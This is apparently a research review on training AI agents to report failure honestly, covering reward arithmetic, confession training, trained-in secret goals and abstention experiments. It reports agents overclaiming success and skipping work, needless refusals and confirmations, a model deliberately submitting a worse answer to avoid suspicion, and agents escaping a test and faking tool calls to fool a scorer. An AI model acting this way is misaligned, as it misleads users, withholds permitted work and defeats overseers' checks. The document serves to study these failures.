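Simple arithmetic shows what an agent would report if it cared only about its score. Suppose it must either claim success or admit failure. A true claim earns 1. The grader catches a false claim with probability q and gives it −k, but otherwise accepts it and gives it 1. An admission earns a, whether or not the work really failed. If the agent's chance of having succeeded is p, claiming success earns on average

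p + (1 − p)[(1 − q) − qk] = 1 − (1 − p)q(1 + k).

This is more than a when

p > 1 − (1 − a)/(q(1 + k)).

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold that the reward encourages. It won't necessarily match the user's best threshold, 1 − C/L, which depends on how much time checks and hidden failures take. The agent doesn't have to do this calculation, because the higher-scoring report becomes more common once training has scored enough runs.

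Suppose an agent knows its chance of success on each of 100 tasks. The chance is 95% on 40 tasks, 85% on 20, 60% on 20 and 15% on 20, so on average it succeeds on 70. The table shows what it would report under four reward rules.

| Reward rule | Threshold | False claims of success | Successes reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, k = 1, a = 0 | None (always claims success) | 30 | 0 |
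| q = 1, k = 1, a = 0 | 0.5 | 13 | 3 |
| q = 1, k = 4, a = 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 15 |
| q = 1, k = 4, a = 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 32 |

When the grader catches only 30% of false claims, a task the agent knows it failed still earns 0.4 on average if the agent reports success, and nothing if it admits the failure. Better knowledge wouldn't prevent overclaiming, because an agent that knew exactly which 30 tasks had failed would still claim success on all of them.

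With a grader that catches everything, raising the penalty from 1 to 4 prevents eight false claims but creates 12 more spurious failure reports. Adding a reward of 0.5 for each admission prevents only three more false claims and creates another 17 spurious failure reports. The agent has the same information in every row. Under the most cautious rule, it reports failure on tasks it thinks are 85% likely to have worked.

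Whether that caution helps depends on whether the user checks the reported failures or redoes the work. With the earlier figures of 300 minutes for a hidden failure and 20 for a check, a user who checks every reported failure loses 1,800 minutes at a threshold of 0.9 and 4,300 at 0.5. A user who redoes the work instead, at 120 minutes a task, loses 7,800 minutes at 0.9 and 6,300 at 0.5.

The problem arises partly because the agent can report only success or failure. If it could say "85% likely to work" and earn the most reward for an accurate number, as in the reward Damani and colleagues tested, it would not need to call the task a failure.

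### Stating the threshold in the instructions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) analyzes a similar incentive for models that answer questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because even a wild guess might be right. In the formula above, these scores correspond to q = 1, k = 0 and a = 0, so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

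They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Putting k = t/(1 − t) into the formula, with a perfect grader and no payment for abstaining, gives a threshold of exactly t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%, 4 to 80% and 9 to 90%. (A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

Telling the model the target lets it adjust its caution to each task. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to use one general level of caution, which will be wrong for many tasks. Users could also state a target to suit the stakes of each task.

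The scheme is harder to apply to agents because their graders miss some false claims. A 90% target needs a penalty of 9 if the grader catches every false claim, but about 32 if it catches only 30% of them. With the larger penalty, if the grader also wrongly penalizes more than 3% of true claims, the agent earns more reward by always reporting failure, even when it is certain that it succeeded. The code reviewers in Farrag's study exceeded that threshold, rejecting 5.9% of sound programs.

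Kalai and colleagues' argument also doesn't explain why agents describe guesses as tested. On SWE-bench, saying "I don't know" means submitting no fix, which is sure to score zero, so the scoring rewards agents for submitting guesses. But an agent can submit a doubtful fix and write that it is doubtful, and the tests will give the code the same score. The habit of describing guesses as tested must therefore come from somewhere else, such as graders that read the message.

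A proof about the best strategy also doesn't show what training does in practice. Damani and colleagues provide some support, noting that rewards that don't penalize guessing often worsen calibration and increase wrong answers in other subjects.

### When giving up pays

In the cases so far, the agent has already done the work. Training can also discourage effort, for example by penalizing long runs. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports two experts' accounts of how this might happen, without experimental evidence for either. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, says that human graders favored long answers, which taught models to keep going. According to Singhal, developers then pushed for concision to save money, and models began to do less than users had asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise says that companies train models to solve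 problems without using too much computing power.

With a weak grader, an agent can do best by skipping the work and claiming to have done it. If q = 0.3, k = 1 and a = 0, a claim with no work behind it earns 0.4 on average. Doing work that has a 50% chance of success raises this to 0.7, so skipping the work is the better strategy if the effort would subtract more than 0.3 from the agent's net reward. Nolan relays a case that fits this pattern, though the anecdote doesn't show why it happened. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and correct, and it reported that all 80 were done after opening 11.

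When a strict grader rewards admissions of failure, the agent can earn reward with the least effort by giving up and saying so. Suppose the grader catches every false claim and deducts 4 from the reward, and doing the work reduces the reward by 0.1. The table shows how likely success must be before the agent earns more reward by trying than by admitting failure at once.

| After doing the work, the agent | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.5 |
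|---|---|---|
| Knows whether it succeeded | 10% | 20% |
| Learns nothing more about whether it succeeded | 82% | 92% |

If an agent can tell whether it succeeded, it can safely try a hard task, because it can always admit failure afterwards. Otherwise, it risks the penalty for a false claim whenever it reports success, so it does best to abandon every task except those it is almost certain to complete. Being able to tell success from failure therefore improves the agent's reports and also makes hard tasks worth attempting.

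An agent that gives up can report this honestly, but the user still gets no work. "I stopped without attempting this" is an accurate report, so a grader that looked only for false claims would not penalize it. "I was unable to do this" is less accurate if the agent never tried, since it implies an effort that the transcript doesn't contain.

The search agents that Xuan and colleagues trained, described earlier, show this strategy most clearly. Their accuracy fell when a wrong answer given with zero confidence carried no penalty. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained on short episodes stopped early even with time left, but those experiments concern episode length, not rewards for admissions. OpenAI counts "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviors it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Asking for permission may also be a way to avoid the work, but OpenAI's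 label doesn't establish a motive.

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure on impossible tasks doesn't directly reward false admissions, because the admission is always correct there. But the agent might learn to give up whenever a task looks hard, if it seldom trains on hard tasks that it can do. This would be goal misgeneralization in the opposite direction. Rewarding finished work on ordinary tasks helps counter it. OpenAI's system card doesn't describe how the company scored GPT-5 for giving up on tasks that the model could have done.

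### Learning to sound transparent

An agent can also satisfy a grader by sounding candid. Suppose a grader catches every false claim and deducts 4, but deducts only 1 if the message contains a caveat, because the agent seems to have been open about its doubts. A caveat on a true claim costs 0.05. Adding the caveat pays when

3(1 − p) > 0.05p,

which is true whenever p is below about 0.98. The agent in the 100-task example is never more than 95% sure, so it would end every report with something like "some areas may benefit from further review". It would incur smaller penalties, and the user would know no more about which 30 tasks had failed.

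The judges that researchers use to measure overclaiming could create this incentive if companies used them as graders in training. Zhang's judge never counts hedges against an agent, and the OverclaimBench judge accepts a vague admission as readily as an exact one. Training on either judge would reward some disclosures without penalizing needless ones.

The arithmetic shows only that this can happen, but models have shaped their work to satisfy whoever might inspect it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

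Letting the grader see more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation found that the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

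## Experiments that train models to admit failure

A model that earns reward for admitting failure will admit failure more often. To find out whether it has also learned to recognize its failures, researchers have to count how often it says it failed when it actually succeeded. For most experiments so far, they have published only part of this count or none of it.

### Tasks that cannot be done

As described earlier, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, because o3 had sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken or tasks it hadn't finished. For GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI built these tasks in three areas where earlier models had been especially deceptive:

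- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish
- questions that needed a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests with something missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

OpenAI then compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on four tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
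|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions: share declined | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The unanswerable questions, many of which rest on false premises, resemble them less, and the improvement there was only nine points. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the new tasks may not explain the whole change.

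OpenAI doesn't mention mixing feasible tasks in with the impossible ones, and it doesn't report how often the model falsely admitted failure. GPT-5 Thinking must also have trained on plenty of ordinary work, but all four tests use cases where the model should admit a problem, so they can't detect false admissions.

OpenAI also ran a monitor over a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. The monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A false report of failure would therefore count if the reasoning described the work as successful, but not if the reasoning contained the same mistaken doubt.

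The same system card has one set of figures relevant to excessive caution. OpenAI reports how often each model answered correctly and how often it answered wrongly on SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions. The remainder is roughly the share of questions the model declined.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
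| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The small GPT-5 model declined about half of the questions but gave almost as many correct answers as its predecessor, o4-mini. If o4-mini had declined the same number of questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. So the new model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This is encouraging, but the card doesn't link the result to the infeasible tasks, and the quiz was so hard for small models that they had few correct answers to lose by declining.

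OpenAI still runs its deception tests on new models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which comes closer to measuring excessive caution than the original four tests do.

### A separate confession

Training on infeasible tasks changes what the model tells the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains the model to write a second report about its main answer and leaves the answer itself alone. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking.

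After answering a request, the model writes a confession in response to a system message. The confession must list every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyze whether the answer followed each one, and describe any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for confessing that it cheated. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the work, the researchers rewarded the model for its answer on some training attempts and for its confession on the rest.

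In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard. It wrote sentences of roughly the right length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, whether or not the number was correct. In the confession, it marked this instruction as not followed and explained that the labels didn't match the real counts.

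The reward model can misjudge whether an answer broke an instruction. OpenAI argues that the method works anyway, because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false one coherent enough to pass. To test this, the researchers deliberately graded both answers and confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, whose scores rose with the weak grader and fell with a stronger one. But by the end of training, it also confessed to nearly every violation. That result covers only answers that broke an instruction, so it can't show whether false confessions also became more common.

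### Confessing to things that didn't happen

The main results come from 12 evaluations, which tested whether the model followed instructions, resisted attempts to get around its safety rules and gave accurate answers, and how it handled an impossible task (writing a script that takes essentially no time to run). In 11 of the 12, the model confessed to at least half of its violations. On average, it broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

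The 4.4% figure can make confessions look more reliable than they are, because it appears to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no rule. It also leaves out false confessions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives all four outcomes for the five evaluations that tested for hallucination (made-up facts).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
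| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

(The figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the rest.) The model confessed after 93% of its hallucinations, but also after 21% of its sound answers. These rates are close to those of the selective agent in the earlier 100-task example. In these tests, 78% of confessions were true, but as in that example, most confessions would be false if errors were rare.

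OpenAI attributes most wrong confessions to honest confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. Unnoticed mistakes explain only missing confessions. Ambiguous instructions can explain confessions to mistakes that never happened, since a careful model may report a violation if it isn't sure what an instruction meant. The confession format probably contributes to these false confessions too, because the model has to list its uncertainties, and doubts about a correct answer can easily read like an admission that the answer was made up.

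False confessions do less harm than false reports of failure in the main answer, because the user need not see them. They mainly waste the time of whoever reviews confessions. But keeping confessions separate from the main answer also means that an agent can tell its user the work is done and confess the opposite to its developer. A user who reads only the main answer then gets no benefit from the confession.

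### Teaching a model to lie and then own up

Confession training uses whatever mistakes the model happens to make, but in *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) created the mistakes themselves. They wrote 385 high-school questions and turned each into two short conversations. In one, the model answers correctly and says yes when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other, it answers incorrectly and admits this when asked. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned to give false answers half of the time and to admit they were false when asked.

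The researchers tested whether this honesty would carry over to a very different situation. They gave the model a job and a secret goal, and told it never to reveal the goal. As an AI tutor, for instance, it had to get the user's email address or send them a suspicious link. As a travel agent, it had to book expensive flights on one airline. Afterwards, the researchers asked it whether it had a secret goal. They also ran each job without a secret goal.

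GPT-4.1 almost always denied having a secret goal before training but usually admitted it afterward, and its average F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. F1 combines the share of secret goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, so false admissions lower the score. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

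The paper puts the rate of false admissions at 0–1%, but its table of outcomes shows a rate of about 11% in the two tutoring tasks, where the trained model claimed to have a secret goal in 43 of 400 interviews in which it had none. It made no false admissions in the other two tasks. F1 scores calculated from the table match those the paper reports for a second wording of the question, so the 0–1% figure may apply to the first wording.

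Even with these errors, the model had become much better at distinguishing the two cases. Across all four tasks in that table, it admitted 779 of 800 real goals and invented 43 goals in 800 interviews where it had none. The distinction was easy, though, because the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, whereas an agent that reports on a bug fix often has to work out whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues also note that the model described what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, which is not enough for a user who wants to know what happened.

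### The price of the lies

As a serious side effect, the training cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 99% to 61% on new questions similar to those in training. The trained model was still 96% accurate when asked whether its answers were true. Its scores on three hard benchmarks held up as long as the researchers asked it to reason step by step. When a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before training.

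Li and colleagues found that they had to train the model on false answers as well as admissions. When they trained it only on the admissions, using wrong answers that someone else had supplied, it revealed no details of its secret goals. They think this is because GPT-4.1 already admitted errors accurately in these simple conversations, which left little for the training to correct. Training it to give false answers made it less honest about them, so training on admissions could then make a difference. Another result supports this explanation. When the model was trained on false answers alone, its accuracy in the follow-up fell from 99% to 72%.

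In another experiment, the same researchers chose difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and trained it to call that answer false. These admissions were correct but contradicted what the model seemed to believe, and most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. Much of it returned when the researchers instead trained the model to defend its wrong answers and reject the right ones. Honesty apparently generalized when the model was trained to report its own view, even a mistaken one. A grader that rewards an agent's admissions of failure solely by the final outcome would sometimes reward the agent for contradicting its own view, when the work failed although all the agent's evidence suggested it was sound.

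In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove the side effect by training on the model's own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 a large set of multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. Two versions of the training used the same questions and format, but one used wrong answers the model had given and the other used wrong answers it never gave.

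They then tested the models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. The model trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong, close to the untrained model's 9%. The model trained on supplied mistakes got 48% wrong, and the original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* produced 43%. Training on the model's own mistakes therefore preserved its accuracy but lost most of the honesty.

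The loss was clearest when the models acted as tutors with a secret goal. When asked directly, the model trained on supplied mistakes scored close to the maximum for admitting the goal, and the model trained on its own mistakes scored much lower.

The researchers also ran a test closer to the training. They supplied an answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for the answer and hide any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score was how much more often the model confessed when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so a model that always confessed would score zero. The model scored 48 percentage points after training on supplied mistakes. After training on its own mistakes it scored 5, which was no better than the untrained model.

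Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that a model might believe its own mistakes and so learn little from disowning them, but training on its frequent mistakes worked about as well as training on its rare ones. They also wondered whether the model had learned only to reject its own answers. It rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other model did (47%, against 27%), but both rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time. All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single training run of each version.

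They conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing, because nobody would release a model that gives so many false answers. Li and colleagues had already tried leaving the working model unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about its transcripts. The copy was less effective than a model questioned about its own work, but it detected secret goals far better than GPT-4.1 without this training.

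### Was there any dishonesty to correct?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that training a model to report honestly helps only if the model would otherwise have been dishonest in the training examples. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practicing that answer. Marks cites the failed attempt to train on admissions alone. As evidence that the right examples help, he points to his own group's work, in which training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. In three of those settings, the researchers had deliberately trained the models to lie.

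Marks applied the same argument to OpenAI's confessions. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, which improved the results only slightly, and nothing in the set-up clearly encouraged it to lie in a confession. Marks therefore doubted that the model had become more honest, and at first suggested that it might have learned to match the grading model's preferences.

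Two of the OpenAI researchers, Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, agreed in reply that the untrained model confessed well, and Wu added that they had found no deliberate omissions in its confessions. But they rejected the explanation about the grader, because the grader had judged each confession's general accuracy during training, while the evaluations used a judge with different instructions that looked for one specific kind of misbehavior. Marks accepted this and suggested instead that the trained model might simply be more thorough, or more inclined to say yes.

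Wu's reply contains the most direct evidence on overcorrection. The grader used in training tended to score longer confessions higher, so the model might have learned to write more. A longer confession contains more sentences that a judge could read as an admission, so Wu reasoned that false confessions should also have become more common if this had happened. Their rate did rise slightly in some of the evaluations, but the researchers left that figure out of the paper.

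So at least part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for confessing, but it's impossible to say how much without knowing the size of the increase. Wu thought this explanation might be right but didn't rule out a real gain in honesty. Barak was cautiously optimistic that a separate channel for honest reports can work and wanted to test it with much more training. Marks's group had tried several versions of such a channel, and none did better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to be honest.

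The two sides also disagree about why confessions improved as the model learned to cheat in the experiment with the weak grader. The OpenAI researchers think this wouldn't have happened without confession training, while Marks weakly expects that it would have. A control run could resolve this, but OpenAI had not done one at the time of the exchange.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Research on question answering measures overcorrection more directly, because researchers can compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. The simplest method trained the model to decline questions it had got wrong all ten times. A second method added a statement of confidence to the answers it knew. A third used all ten attempts as training examples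 and replaced only the wrong ones with "I don't know".

They defined an "over-conservativeness score" as the share of the questions the model could originally answer that it declined after training. The table compares this with the share it declined among questions it couldn't answer. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, calculated from the two rates.

| Method | Declined, couldn't answer | Declined, could answer | d′ |
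|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline, no training | 34% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Decline if all ten attempts were wrong | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Same, with stated confidence | 59% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Replace each wrong attempt | 68% | 16% | 1.5 |

All three kinds of training improved discrimination over simply allowing the model to decline, but the last two methods had the same d′. Replacing each wrong attempt prevented more false answers only because it made the model more likely to decline overall. The model originally answered about 737 of every 1,000 questions correctly. This method made it decline about 117 of those and up to 178 of the 263 it couldn't answer.

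The model trained this way was more cautious on a second, unfamiliar set of questions, where it declined 24% of those it could originally answer, and d′ fell to 1.1. It did much better when the questions it could answer were easy to tell apart from those it couldn't. It declined 86% of questions about scientific papers published after its training, but only 9% of questions that it almost certainly knew the answer to. The training doesn't seem to have made the model less useful in general. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated it 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 before the training.

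*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces excessive refusals to conflicts in the training data. If researchers sort questions only by whether the model got them right, they may label one question with an answer and a very similar one with "I don't know". The model's knowledge can also change during training, which leaves some labels out of date. The researchers reduced the conflicts between similar questions, and the resulting refusals, by also considering how certain the model was. Filtering out questions with outdated labels also improved the results.

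### Rewards that leave room for an answer

Newer methods use reinforcement learning to control how often a model declines to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards. The simpler one gives −1 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", and it quickly drove abstention almost to zero. The other gives −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1, the formula derived earlier implies that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. With this reward, the model abstained more over time on one group of questions and less on another, so the change was not a general increase in caution.

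*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining for each question instead of keeping it fixed. The training method already samples several answers to the same question, and *TIAR* uses these samples as a sign of the model's confidence when setting the reward. The method scored better than a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, only slightly more than half, but it kept the original accuracy and achieved the best F1 score for abstention in five of six categories.

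*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model first trained on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to avoid biasing it toward answering or declining. When the model declines, it must also say what information is missing or ask a useful question. This gives the user something to act on and makes a needless refusal easier to spot, because the user can see that the supposedly missing information was there.

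Excessive abstention may also spread beyond factual questions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used question-answering data to find a pattern in models' internal activity linked to abstaining, then artificially strengthened it. Abstention rose to 88–98% on questions where declining was appropriate, but also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on ordinary conversational openers. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", one model replied that it had no earlier conversation to go on. The researchers altered the models directly instead of training them, and training on trivia did not harm the Llama model's general helpfulness in this way. But the experiment suggests that declining a trivia question and holding back in ordinary conversation partly depend on the same mechanism.

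### How far this carries over to agents

With a trivia question, as with a finished task, a model has to decide whether its answer is good enough to state. The experiments with "I don't know" show that training can improve this decision and still make a model decline to answer 10–24% of the questions it can answer correctly. They don't show how large the effect would be for agents. The models tested were old and small, and they answered from memory, with no way to look anything up. An agent that doubts its work can run another test, which is better than declining.

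OpenAI's infeasible tasks are more like the easily sorted questions. A missing image or a dead network connection is usually obvious, so a model can learn to report it without becoming doubtful about ordinary work. But because these gaps are obvious, the tasks may teach little about subtler ones. Smyth and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 models, which came after this training, on long but feasible work, and the models still often claimed complete reviews they hadn't done.

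One study suggests that agents may make the opposite error and continue with tasks they can't complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several agents had solved and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. People who checked a sample of the altered tasks agreed that about 94% were impossible. The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. The models wrongly continued between 23.5% and 73.9% of the time.

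The two models best at stopping, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also had the lowest success rates on the original, feasible tasks.

| Model | Wrongly continued on impossible tasks | Succeeded on feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

They may have stopped on some tasks that they could have finished, or they may just have been worse at the work. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often models stopped on feasible tasks, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. The gap also varies by task. On one set of tasks that used a large collection of real software tools, GPT-5.5's success rate was 20 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, but on simulated customer service it was 3 points higher. The study tested existing models, so it can't show whether honesty training caused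 any of this.

Work reports also cover more than one outcome. In a case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch and wrote "Done." The user's proposed change tracked a different branch, so it didn't include the agent's work. "I could not complete this task" would have been defensible, and a grader that rewards admissions might well have accepted it. But the merge and the tests were sound, and the agent only had to push the changes to the right branch. None of these experiments trains an agent to admit that one gap while reporting that the rest of the work succeeded.

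## Caveats and abstention in released models after honesty training

Comparing a released model with the one it replaced can show whether the new model hedges or abstains more, but it can't isolate the effect of honesty training, because companies change many other things between releases. The most useful case is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called honesty one of the model's most prominent improvements and wrote that early testers found the model more likely to flag uncertainties about its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the test results, a few of which also bear on excessive caution.

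### Summaries of flawed work

Anthropic ran one test that resembles an agent writing its final report. It used records of coding sessions that had not fully succeeded. Tests still failed, a requested feature was missing, or the agent had made a design decision without approval. Anthropic presented each session to the model as its own work and asked for a summary, either as a status report or as the description for a proposed code change. Anthropic worded some requests neutrally and in others told the model that it seemed to have done a great job. It never asked whether anything had gone wrong.

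Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of its summaries, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had given to only a few organizations. By these figures, the drop is more than sevenfold, though Anthropic calls it fivefold. Opus 4.8 improved almost as much over its direct predecessor, Opus 4.7.

According to the launch announcement, Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in "code it has written" unmentioned. If that claim rests on this test, it is slightly overstated, because the model under test hadn't produced the sessions. It may be easier for a model to list faults in work it didn't do. The distinction can matter, since Chaurasia and colleagues found that training a model on its own mistakes had very different effects from training it on supplied ones.

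Every session in the test contained a failure, so the test can't count false alarms. A model that found fault with all its work would score well as long as its complaints included the real problem.

The missing false-alarm rate matters more when failures are rare. A rough estimate can again assume that a hidden failure wastes 300 minutes and a check takes 20. If 30 of 100 sessions contain a failure, Opus 4.8 would leave about seven fewer failures hidden than Mythos Preview, which saves about 2,000 minutes after allowing for the extra checks. Opus 4.8 would still save time overall if it raised a false alarm about all 70 sound sessions and Mythos Preview raised almost none, since 70 checks take 1,400 minutes. If only 5 sessions in 100 fail, however, the saving is about 335 minutes, and 17 extra false alarms would cancel it.

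### Tests that doubt alone can't pass

Two of the other tests require the model to get something right, so a model can't do well on them just by being cautious.

In the first test, Anthropic gave the model data to analyze that included a few flawed points. Sometimes it also supplied a small program that handled those points badly, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. If two of ten thermometers are broken and the other eight read 20 degrees, that program would report an average of 16. The model should notice the problem, correct it and report the number the user asked for. Models that failed had usually noticed that the program was doing something questionable but reported its number anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported a false number on this test.

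In the second, the model had to work out what a deliberately misleading program would do. For instance, one function silently capped a value it received from another part of the program, so a model that guessed from the names in the code would get the answer wrong. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did.

Anthropic's "overconfidence" test asked the model for the exact command for a software tool that it hadn't encountered in training. In one version, the model had no way to look the command up, and the right response was to admit not knowing. In the other, the user quoted a teammate's subtly incorrect example, and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 was close to perfect on both, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. But a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would get a perfect score on the first version. In the second, every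 example was wrong, so the test can't detect a model that won't endorse a correct example even after checking it.

The table sorts these tests, and some others in the same system card, by whether a model could do well by doubting everything.

| Test | Good response | Opus 4.8's result | Would constant doubt do well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | Correct the calculation, then report the number | No false numbers | No |
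| Misleading program | Trace the code to the right answer | No wrong answers | No |
| Science and math questions where the user suggests a wrong answer | Reach the right answer anyway | Better than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, worse than Mythos Preview | No |
| Summaries of flawed work | Mention the failures | Left them out 3.7% of the time | Yes, if it listed enough possible faults |
| Unfamiliar command, no way to check | Admit not knowing | Near perfect | Yes |
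| Unfamiliar command, incorrect example | Check the example and reject it | Near perfect | Yes, if it also ran the check |
| Questions that assume something false | Reject the assumption however the user words the question | Best of the models tested | Yes |
| Requests that need a missing tool | Explain that the tool isn't there | Best of the models tested | Yes |
| Requests that mention a missing attachment or conversation | Ask for it | Slightly below Opus 4.7, within the margin of error | Yes |

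Opus 4.8 improved on the tests at the top of the table and on most of those below, so it hadn't simply learned to doubt more. It also did more careful work. The tests don't show whether it objects to things that are fine, because none of them includes a correct example, a true assumption or an attachment that is really there.

Part of the improvement may have come from removing some training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, but found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and dropped it for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the misbehavior seen in Opus 4.7, but it performed worse because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding honest reports.

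Anthropic also warns that its diligence tests are short "toy" exercises that predict little about long sessions, where these failures are most likely. In OverclaimBench, even Opus 5, which was released two months after Opus 4.8, gave misleading reports in most of its incomplete reviews. Opus 4.8's system card includes five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and Anthropic labels two of them fabrication.

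### Fewer wrong answers and more "I don't know"

Anthropic trains Claude to answer factual questions when it is confident and to decline when it isn't. It tested this on four sets of questions, without giving Claude access to the web. The first was an internal set of hard questions, the second was Google's version of the SimpleQA quiz, and the third covered 42 economically important topics. The fourth was in twelve languages, and each question came from a Wikipedia article that had existed in only one of those languages.

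Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models on all four sets, mainly by declining to answer when it was unsure rather than by getting more questions right. Its net score (right answers minus wrong answers) was about level with Opus 4.7's. It scored higher on two sets and lower on two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

If a model gives fewer wrong answers and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) stays the same, it must also give fewer right ones. In an invented case with 100 questions, the old model gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. The new one gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Both have a net score of 30, because the new model gives ten fewer right answers as well as ten fewer wrong ones.

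That is better than declining 20 questions at random, which would have lost about 13 right answers and prevented only 7 wrong ones, since the old model was right on two thirds of the questions it answered. But the old model could have got the same result by raising its threshold for answering, if it already had some idea of which answers were doubtful. So an unchanged net score is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

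Users might still prefer the new model. The net score counts the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one. If the harm is three times the benefit, the old model in the example scores −30 and the new one −10.

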